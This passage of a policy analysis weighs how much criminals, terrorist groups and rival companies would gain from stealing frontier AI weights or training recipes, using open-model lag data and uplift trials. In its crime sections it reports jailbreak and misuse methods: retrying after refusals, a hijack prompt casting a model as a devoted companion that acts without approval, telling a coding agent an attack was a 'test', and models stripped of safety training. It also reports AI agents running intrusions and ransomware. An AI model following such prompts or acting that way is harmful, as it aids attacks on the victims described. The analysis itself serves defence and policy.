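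This only partly weakens the case for treating theft as a special danger. The company can still inspect the customer's training examples, filter what the altered model writes, close the account, or decline to offer fine-tuning on its most dangerous models. A thief with the weights faces none of these obstacles. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model, and the cheap attack on it does not show how well the same attempt would work against a company that now expects it.

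### How far behind are open-weight models?

The main objection to worrying about stolen weights is that anyone will soon be able to download a model nearly as good. If open-weight models trail frontier models by a few months, a thief carries out a difficult and risky operation for only a few months' advantage.

Several groups have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, mostly by finding when closed models first reached an open model's current score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measures general ability with Epoch AI's combined capability score, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of that score built for hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. It assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and its July assessment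 of GLM-5.2 compared general ability and hacking (CAISI, 2026). The newest figures, from December, come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) and from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which tested the latest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Source | Date (2026) | Skill | Open-weight model | Lag |
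|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May | General | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | May | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Benchmark scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
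| AISI | December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 to 5 months |

The last figure is the time from Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5 in June to Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, or to November, when Moonshot published the weights.

All the estimates put the lag between three and eight months, but they differ on whether it is longer for dangerous skills than for general ones. Epoch AI's two figures suggest a longer lag in hacking, though they come from different months and different models. CAISI found a shorter lag in hacking for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from February 2026 on hacking but one from December 2025 overall. In AISI's July evaluation, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks that each test one skill, but nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI trusts the result for long attacks less because it rests on fewer tests.

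The open models' lag also shows no steady trend. In hacking, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so 4 to 7 months was an improvement for the open models, but by December the institute judged that the gap had broadly held. In general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of the group's findings, shows an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

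None of these hacking figures can be applied to biology. The closest evidence is OpenAI's study, which compared an open model from August 2025 with o3, released that April. The open model roughly equalled o3 on SecureBio's tests and did worse on OpenAI's own. That suggests open models trail closed ones by four months or more, but it is a single comparison, more than a year old, and the open model had received expert training in biology.

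The models people can already download strengthen the objection. In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and colleagues reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and each attack cost about $1,000. An attacker with that model and unpatched targets has little need to steal weights from Anthropic or OpenAI.

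Open models can also be cheaper to use. At developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack in AISI's July tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thief would pay for chips rather than the advertised price, so the true difference may be smaller. But a stolen frontier model could well cost more to run, and many attackers would do better with a free model and several attempts.

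### When a few months matter

A lag in months is an average over everything a model can do. For any particular harm, the stolen model matters only if it can do something that the free ones cannot.

Suppose that closed models first become good enough for some dangerous task at time t₀, and open models follow after a lag of L months. Someone who steals the newest weights at time t, on or after t₀, has a capability that nobody can download for

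W = max(0, t₀ + L − t)

months. If L is six, a theft on the day of the crossing gives six months, and a theft four months later gives two. After six months the theft adds nothing for that task, and before t₀ it adds nothing either, because the stolen model is not yet good enough. Most thefts at most times would therefore gain little for a given kind of harm, while one just after a threshold could gain a great deal.

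The published lags also start from a model's release, so a thief who steals a finished model before its release gains extra lead time, equal to the months the developer still needs for testing and preparation. During those months, the company is often still deciding which safeguards the model needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. A stolen copy of such a model would have the capability that worried the testers without the filters added in response.

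Hacking went through such a period in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. AISI warned in July that the 4-to-7-month lag did not predict when open models would make the same jump. Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found in a joint preliminary test that it performed significantly below the newest closed models. No open model matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new tests until Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. For part of the year, a thief with the newest closed weights would have had hacking skills that no open model could provide.

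Whether this head start leads to more harm depends on how defenders use the time. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar tools become public. Someone who steals a model during that period can attack systems that defenders have not yet repaired. If defenders don't prepare, theft mainly brings forward an attack that someone with a free model could have made half a year later.

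The objection also assumes that companies will keep publishing models that cross each new threshold. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before deciding to release it, and a developer that found a serious danger could keep the weights private. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds only slightly to the one before. If developers of open models do stop at some level of danger, open models could lag years behind closed ones beyond that level, and stolen weights would become far more valuable to attackers who cannot train a model themselves.

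## What would criminals gain?

Criminals could use stolen weights to commit other crimes, such as breaking into networks or writing fraudulent emails. They could also sell the weights or demand a ransom from the developer. A stolen training recipe would be useful only for sale or ransom, because criminals would have to train a model with it before they could use it for other crimes, and a crime syndicate could not afford to train a frontier model.

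That rule has small exceptions. A gang could apply a stolen post-training technique to a free model, though gpt-oss barely improved when OpenAI's researchers gave it extra training in hacking. The code repository that holds a recipe may also contain passwords and access keys, which criminals already know how to exploit.

### What criminals use already

On November 24, 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model plan and carry out a break-in step by step. Their developers meant them for testing a client's defences. Attackers combined them with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

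The attacks exploited known weaknesses that the victims could have repaired, according to the officials quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). They said AI tools had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave a typical attacker "no new capability".

The FBI issued a similar warning on December 5. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting governments, police forces and critical infrastructure since at least October. Attackers had been using one framework, ARTEX, since August against targets in ten sectors, including finance and healthcare. The FBI named no groups, so some of these attackers may work for states rather than for profit.

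ARTEX is free, and its author published it in July. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, but that did little to stop its spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers.

These attacks often use old models. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that many groups do well enough with older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If the model refuses, the attacker starts a new session and tries again. Johnson reports that in an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker simply named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited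 a flaw in how the organisation's website handled database queries.

Other criminals take over models that someone else is running. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and in the summer of 2026 an attack program connected to it and sent its complete instructions. According to Markovic (2026), *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the instructions told the model to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. To overcome refusals, they told it to play a fictional companion devoted to its operator. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them from people or programs searching for usable models or trying stolen access keys.

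Criminals also deceive commercial services directly. Russian-speaking operators of the Aurora ransomware told the AI agent in Cursor, a coding tool, that they were running a test, then used the agent in attacks on seven companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (2026).

| Source of the model | Who pays to run it | Who can cut the criminal off |
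|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the criminal's own or rented chips | The criminal | Nobody, unless the chips' owner notices |
| Somebody else's unprotected model server | The server's owner | The server's owner |
| Stolen or resold access to a commercial model | Often the account holder | The account holder or the AI company |
| The criminal's own account, with a jailbreak | The criminal | The AI company |
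| Stolen weights | The criminal | Nobody, unless the chips' owner notices |

This table shows no difference between stolen weights and open weights. Both also keep the criminal's plans private, which the people who sent their instructions to Symantec's decoy failed to do. A gang therefore gains from theft only if the stolen model is much better at something profitable than the models the gang can already use.

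Most criminals would probably gain little from stolen weights or recipes. Fraud needs fluent, convincing messages in the victim's language, and free models already write those well. Many computer break-ins need only an unpatched vulnerability and some patience. Criminals might gain more when attacking better-defended targets, because in 2026 one model seemed capable enough to make such attacks feasible.

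### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and judged it too good at hacking for general release. The company instead offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the programme as limited to a few major technology companies. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. This ability made its weights more likely than any other model's to be worth stealing for a criminal gang.

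Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates two skills an attacker needs. One is finding a weakness in software. The other is writing an exploit, a working method of using that weakness to make the software do something its owner does not want.

Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits. It could often write one that let the attacker run any program on the target machine, which earlier models could rarely do. On Epoch AI's hacking score, which combines about fifteen tests, it was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It also took over a simulated network called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, when every other model had failed all ten.

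The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

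A gang with these weights would therefore have gained most against targets that keep their software up to date. It could have turned obscure flaws into working exploits, then used them or sold them to other criminals. It would have gained little against a hospital or small company that has left a known flaw unpatched for years.

The gang's gain from stealing Mythos Preview also depends on what it could have rented instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a commercial model from the same month, was about three months ahead of the trend, so Mythos Preview's lead over it was roughly four months of normal progress. The two confidence intervals overlap, and the true lead could be much smaller or larger. But GPT-5.5 came with safeguards and monitoring, which stolen weights would not have.

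A criminal's gain also depends on when in a model's development they steal it. An earlier internal version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview performed very close to GPT-5.5 on hacking tests. Someone who stole that version would have taken an enormous risk to get roughly the hacking skill that OpenAI was already selling to the public, or was about to.

### How long the advantage would have lasted

Open models caught up in November with Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview. A gang that stole Mythos Preview the day it was announced would therefore have had at most about seven months before anyone could download something as good. Stealing the same file in December would be nearly worthless for hacking. RUSI, a British defence think tank, foresaw this in a commentary that described Mythos as one of a class of capabilities that would probably spread, rather than a single model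 that anyone could contain.

Defenders shorten the advantage further by fixing the flaws that the model would find. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

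The defenders also had far more computing power. Running a trillion-weight model on one rented server for seven months would cost a gang about $385,000, at the prices used earlier. The $100 million in credits set aside for Project Glasswing is about 260 times as much, though the real ratio of computing is smaller because credits at a company's advertised price buy less computing than the same money spent on chips. But the defenders had to search everything they own, while a gang needs only one good flaw in one rich target. Many organisations also install security fixes late or never.

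A new gap may have opened since. On December 1, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, in which AISI had planted no flaw for them to find. If no open model can yet do the same, stealing those two models' weights would now give a thief what stealing Mythos Preview's would have given in April.

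### Selling weights or a recipe

*Cyberattaque contre Mistral AI* (Durand, 2026) reports the one known asking price for an AI company's stolen code. In May 2026, hackers wanted $25,000 for about five gigabytes of Mistral's internal code. Mistral confirmed the attack and said the repositories were not critical.

A recipe that cut the cost of a 10²⁶-operation run tenfold would save its user more than $170 million, nearly 7,000 times the asking price. The simplest explanation for the low price is that the files contained little of Mistral's recipe. But even a thief with the whole recipe would struggle to sell it for anything near its value. The only buyers who could use it are companies and states with thousands of chips, and criminals who advertise on public forums are badly placed to find them. Buyers also can't judge a recipe without reading it, and after reading it they have less reason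 to pay.

Weights are easier to sell than training recipes because far more people could use them, and the seller can prove that the model works by letting a buyer query it without handing over the file. But after the first sale, the buyer can sell copies too. A similar problem may explain the September advertisement for Mistral's code.

A gang could avoid that problem by keeping the file and selling access to it. In the earlier illustration, one server costs $55,000 a month and handles 500 simple conversations at once, so the gang would cover its costs by charging 500 subscribers $110 a month each. If the server ran five long hacking tasks instead, each of five subscribers would have to pay $11,000 a month. Resellers of stolen accounts already supply this market and pay nothing for the computing, so they can always undercut the gang. To compete, the gang would need a model that is clearly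 better than what the resellers offer or that never refuses.

A public service would also be dangerous to run, because investigators could subscribe and compare the model's answers with those of the original. They could then look for the servers, the payments and the people behind the service. A gang that uses the model privately on one rented server is much harder to notice, but it gives up the income from subscribers.

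### Holding them to ransom

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that its operators can demand money for the key. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described a version designed for AI models. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it searches for about 180 types of file, including weights and training data. An AI agent ran the attack. When its first attempt to deliver the ransomware failed, the agent wrote and revised six scripts in under five and a half minutes until one worked.

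Sysdig estimated that rebuilding an affected model would cost between $75,000 and $500,000, which is typical for an ordinary company's model but far less than for a frontier developer's. The ransomware could not copy files out, so its operators destroyed models without stealing them. This method would probably work badly against a frontier developer, which keeps copies of its weights on all the servers that answer customers' questions.

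A threat to publish would hurt such a developer more. In August 2026, someone released stolen material from the unfinished video game Grand Theft Auto VI every day for a week. *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* (Kapko, 2026) reports that security researchers recognised this as a familiar method of extortion. A gang could use the same method with an unreleased AI model. It could prove that it has the model with a small part of the file, which is useless on its own, and then demand payment.

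A stolen recipe works at least as well for extortion as stolen weights. The gang needs no chips to publish a document, and if competitors read it, the developer could lose a lead worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The threat also remains after the developer replaces its current model. Whether the gang holds weights or a recipe, the developer has a strong reason not to pay, because it can never confirm that the gang has deleted its copies.

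Stealing weights for ransom could do the most damage outside the company. If the developer refuses to pay and the gang publishes the weights, anyone can get the model, including people who want to do something much worse than steal money.

### Whether a gang would try

Suppose a crime syndicate, at OC3 on RAND's scale, wants to use a stolen model for its own crimes. Let K be the cost of the attempt, p the chance that it succeeds, W (as before) the months until a free model is as good, m the extra profit per month compared with the gang's present tools, and c the monthly cost of the server. Leaving aside the risk of prison, the theft pays if

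p · W · (m − c) > K

Suppose a gang spends $1 million on an attempt with a one in ten chance of success, and the stolen model would stay ahead of free ones for six months and run on a server that costs $55,000 a month. To justify the attempt on average, the model would have to bring in more than $1.7 million a month beyond what the gang could earn with a free one. If the lead is only two months, the figure rises to about $5 million. A leading ransomware group might expect that much from a model that could break into well-defended companies. For most gangs, the same $1 million would buy many attacks with tools that already work.

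The NCSC's annual review supports the same conclusion. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Criminals who want money have little need for the best model as long as easy victims remain. But if defenders use AI to fix old vulnerabilities, m will rise, because a gang with ordinary tools will find fewer systems it can break into.

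Developers can also raise K and lower p. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the third of their five security levels for recipes gives meaningful protection against organised cybercrime and insiders. That level includes separated networks, supplier checks and programmes for spotting disloyal staff. They think a normal company could probably achieve it.

The calculation assumes that the gang set out to steal a model, but a gang that attacks many organisations at once may get into an AI company by chance. Hackers known as TeamPCP tampered with widely used software and compromised more than a thousand organisations, including Mistral, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). In August, police arrested two Australians, aged 21 and 23, as alleged core members. Such a gang has already paid for the break-in, so K is close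 to zero, and a stolen model only has to earn more than the servers cost to run it. But the gang is more likely to get code than weights, because weights are kept on better-guarded machines, and it can only try to sell the code or demand a ransom from the company.

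## What would terrorist groups gain?

Most terrorist attacks use guns, knives, vehicles or simple bombs, and the people who plan them need little advice. Stolen weights matter more to the rarer groups that want to kill hundreds or thousands of people but do not know how. Chemical and biological weapons require knowledge that few people have and that a group cannot ask for openly. A capable model without safeguards could take the place of an expert and answer the group's questions for months, and nobody outside the group could read them.

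A terrorist group needs a capable model only once and has no competitors to outpace, so it hardly matters that the stolen weights will become outdated. The group also needs little computing power. In the largest laboratory trial of AI advice for novices, each volunteer had up to 156 hours. Renting the B200 server from the earlier example for that long would cost about $12,000, and running a model with ten trillion weights would cost about $95,000.

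A terrorist group that stole only a training recipe would have to spend something like $190 million on a training run before it could use the model. Small specialised biological models may be an exception because they cost far less to train.

### Will a model help a terrorist?

Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, ran a first test of this in 2026. Its founder, Adam Hadley, described the results in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It sent each harmful request once and did not argue with refusals. Almost a third of the responses gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what an ordinary search would return.

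Models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user said they wanted to cause harm, and with 42 per cent when the same user claimed to be a researcher. They refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives but answered roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection and using AI agents to plan. Two of the 27 models were versions of open models that third parties had stripped of their safety training and posted online. These two complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

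A terrorist group can therefore download a free model that complies with almost any request. Like a criminal gang, it gains from stealing a model only if the stolen one gives better answers.

The test is weaker evidence of the quality of answers than of compliance. Hadley reports that 15 of the 27 models produced at least one response on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what a search of public sources could gather, and that nine gave accurate, usable procedures. But a model needed only one such response in about 90 to count among the 15, which is a low bar, and the graders judged text, not attempts to follow it. Hadley calls all the figures lower bounds because real users persist after a refusal. That is fair for compliance, but it doesn't show that the help would work.

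Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an assistant. They killed more than 70 people in total, but the count does not show how many of the attacks would have failed without AI. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, whom Hadley cites, argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley agrees with nearly all of this but thinks a stripped model on private hardware fits that description well. That is true of a small model, but a frontier-sized one still needs a rented server and someone who can set it up.

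### Trials with novices

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does with a tool than without it. They measure it by giving similar people the same task, some with AI and some without.

AI gives novices a large uplift on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 novices, who had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had scores on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not making full use of them.

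Laboratory work gave a very different result. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, published an organiser's account of a trial held in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's o3 had recently outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and the organisers wanted to know whether a novice could use such knowledge in the laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the rest could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the volunteers used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety filters were switched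 off, so the volunteers with models had something close to what a thief who stole the weights would have.

In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent) and got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows better than text how to handle equipment.

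The result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. The models are also well over a year old. On the other hand, the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which a terrorist group would have to obtain for itself.

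A large uplift in a trial may not cause an equally large rise in attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

Other trials have asked people only to plan an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cites an early RAND study that compared 15 teams, some with models from the summer of 2023 and some without, and found no significant difference in the quality of their plans. In the paper's own study, run at Amazon, non-experts planned attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Some of the AI-assisted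 plans contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the researchers could confirm a significant and sizeable improvement only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material.

Nearly all these trials compare AI with a web search. A group considering stolen weights in late 2026 would instead compare them with the best open model it could strip of refusals. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that made this kind of comparison. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, some using an unreleased version of Beam and others using Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. But the trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The best measurement of the difference between open and closed models is still OpenAI's from 2025, in which a specially trained gpt-oss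 came close to o3.

### What developers find in their own models

Developers test for biological and chemical risks before a release and publish some of the results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, uses two thresholds:

- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results.
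- **CB-2:** the model can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

The risk from small terrorist groups falls mainly under the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic could not determine with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses that threshold, so it treats the model as if it does. Its protections include real-time conversation filters, limits on who may use the model with fewer filters, and security against theft of the weights. Anyone who stole the weights could bypass both the filters and the access limits.

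Anthropic asked outside and in-house experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much the model helped them devise catastrophic scenarios. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it 0. In a review on the forum LessWrong, MCNAIR objects that such a consequential judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts.

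The errors that reviewers noted may matter more than the scores. Mythos 5.1 misjudged scale by a factor of ten or more and presented guesses as established figures. It also told users that practical obstacles would not be a problem, then changed its plan when they objected. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others tended to build on them. A group that turns to a model because it has no expert is therefore less likely to notice when the model is wrong.

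Someone who already has training gains more. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), five worrying cases that the company disclosed in September involved scientists, whose research could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic could see and block those conversations, which it could not have done if the scientists had used a stolen copy.

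The models keep improving, though their judgement remains poor. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November system card on an exercise in which teams wrote research plans with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for plans written with Claude Opus 5.5. No plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

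### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of advice

The strongest historical reason for doubt comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars by some estimates, its own laboratories, and members with university training in chemistry and biology. It tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax around Tokyo and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with either. Its chemists did make sarin, a nerve agent, which the cult used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The sarin attacks also injured thousands.

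Aum had far more money, time and skill than a small cell would have, and its biological programme still failed. The cult also struggled to keep its work secret. In January 1995, a newspaper reported traces of sarin near its compound, and the cult made the batch for the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid. A model cannot supply buildings and materials, or stop members from talking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says some experts think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices.

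But some of Aum's failures came from a lack of knowledge. The anthrax it sprayed in 1993 was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. A competent adviser might have pointed that out, even if other causes of failure remained.

A simple calculation shows how much this might matter. If a plot has n steps that must all succeed, and step i succeeds with probability pᵢ once the earlier ones have, then the whole plot succeeds with probability

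P = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

Suppose a plot has four steps, each with a one in five chance of success. The whole plot then succeeds 0.16 per cent of the time. If a model raises the chance of success from 20 to 40 per cent on two of the steps, the plot's chance rises to 0.64 per cent. If it does so on all four, the plot's chance rises to 2.6 per cent, sixteen times the original figure. Most plots would still fail, but the danger grows quickly as models become useful for more of the steps. The 2025 laboratory trial showed no sign of such compounding. The estimated improvement for the three core tasks together was 1.32-fold, no greater than for a single typical task, although both estimates are very uncertain.

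Newer models may help with more steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites work in which current frontier models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models can now watch and listen while someone works and offer real-time advice, which might supply some of the help that the 2025 volunteers got from YouTube. Neither finding shows that a novice would succeed. Materials also remain a barrier. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could get around the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders, the model succeeded, but not reliably.

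### How a group might get the weights

Even the well-resourced terrorist organisations that RAND places at OC3 might be unable to steal a frontier model's weights, and a small cell without skilled hackers has almost no chance. A terrorist group is more likely to depend on someone else stealing them.

| Route | What the group needs | Who else gets the model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own break-in | Skilled hackers, months of work and up to $1 million | Nobody, at first |
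| An insider | A sympathetic employee who can copy the weights | Nobody, at first |
| A gift or sale | A thief willing to deal with terrorists | The thief and any other buyers |
| Access to a copy that someone else runs | An account | The operator's other customers |
| A public leak | A download and a rented server | Everyone |

An insider would have to be one of the few employees who can read the whole file, and would have to copy it out unnoticed.

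A criminal gang with stolen weights might sell them to anyone who pays, though a sale to terrorists would bring intelligence agencies as well as police after the gang. A state might support a terrorist group but would probably hesitate to give it the weights, because doing so would mean losing control of a valuable secret, and others might trace an attack back to that state.

Either could instead run the model and let the group ask questions. Hadley warns that a stripped open-weight frontier model, hosted in a country with lax rules, would be available to anyone with an account. The group would then need no hardware or technical skill. But it would have to trust the operator, who could read every question, and investigators might open accounts too.

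A public leak would require the least effort from a terrorist group. Weights for a Meta model leaked in 2023, and weights for a Mistral model leaked in 2024. The leaker doesn't have to want to help terrorists. A gang might publish the weights because the developer refused to pay a ransom, or an employee might publish them out of a belief in open models.

A leak is the worst case because it reaches every group at once. Suppose that 100 groups around the world would use the model for a mass-casualty attack, and that it gives each an extra one in 1,000 chance of success in a year. If one group has the weights, the added risk of at least one successful attack that year is 0.1 per cent. If all 100 have them, it is

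1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of a hundredfold rise in the number of users. Many incompetent groups can together be more dangerous than one fairly competent group, and a leak also reaches the occasional group that has trained scientists, as Aum did.

No one can recall a leaked file, and a version without refusals would probably follow it. Hadley notes that such versions of open models circulate on the same public sites as the originals. If open-weight developers decide that an equally capable model is too dangerous to publish, the leaked copy could remain the most dangerous one available for years. Governments and companies would then have to rely on defences outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, better disease surveillance and drugs that work against many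 viruses.

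## What would rival AI companies gain?

A rival AI company already has the chips, data and engineers that criminals and terrorist groups lack, so it can use a stolen training recipe in its next training run. Stolen weights are less useful to it, because it cannot safely sell a stolen model and probably has a good one already. It gains less from either theft because it can get part of the same benefit by hiring a competitor's staff or by training on the answers of a competitor's models.

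### Why a recipe suits a company with chips

A rival company can take one stolen technique, such as a better way to filter web text, and add it to its own methods without changing the rest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that losing such insights could wipe out leads that took years and billions of dollars to build.

If the earlier estimates of progress in algorithms are right, a rival six months behind would cut its computing needs by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 by stealing the leader's whole recipe. That would save $78 million to $111 million on a $190 million training run. The rival would probably spend the money on training a better model.

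A single technique is worth less, and its value depends on how soon the rival would have learned it anyway. Let s be the share of the training bill that the technique saves, R the company's monthly spending on training, and D the number of months by which the theft brings the technique forward. The theft then saves

s · R · D

Suppose the technique saves the company 20 per cent of the $50 million it spends each month. The theft then saves $120 million if the company would otherwise have learned the technique a year later, or $30 million if it would have learned it three months later.

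D may often be short. Researchers at competing companies work on similar problems and read the same papers, so they sometimes reach the same answer independently. They also change jobs. OpenAI says that 400 Apple employees have joined it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). That dispute concerns plans for devices, not training methods, but it suggests how many people can move between two companies.

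US trade-secret law allows a company to use an idea it discovered independently, and California generally does not let employers stop their staff from joining a competitor. Companies can still sue over stolen secrets, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies are doing so more often, partly because other legal protections for AI technology are weak.

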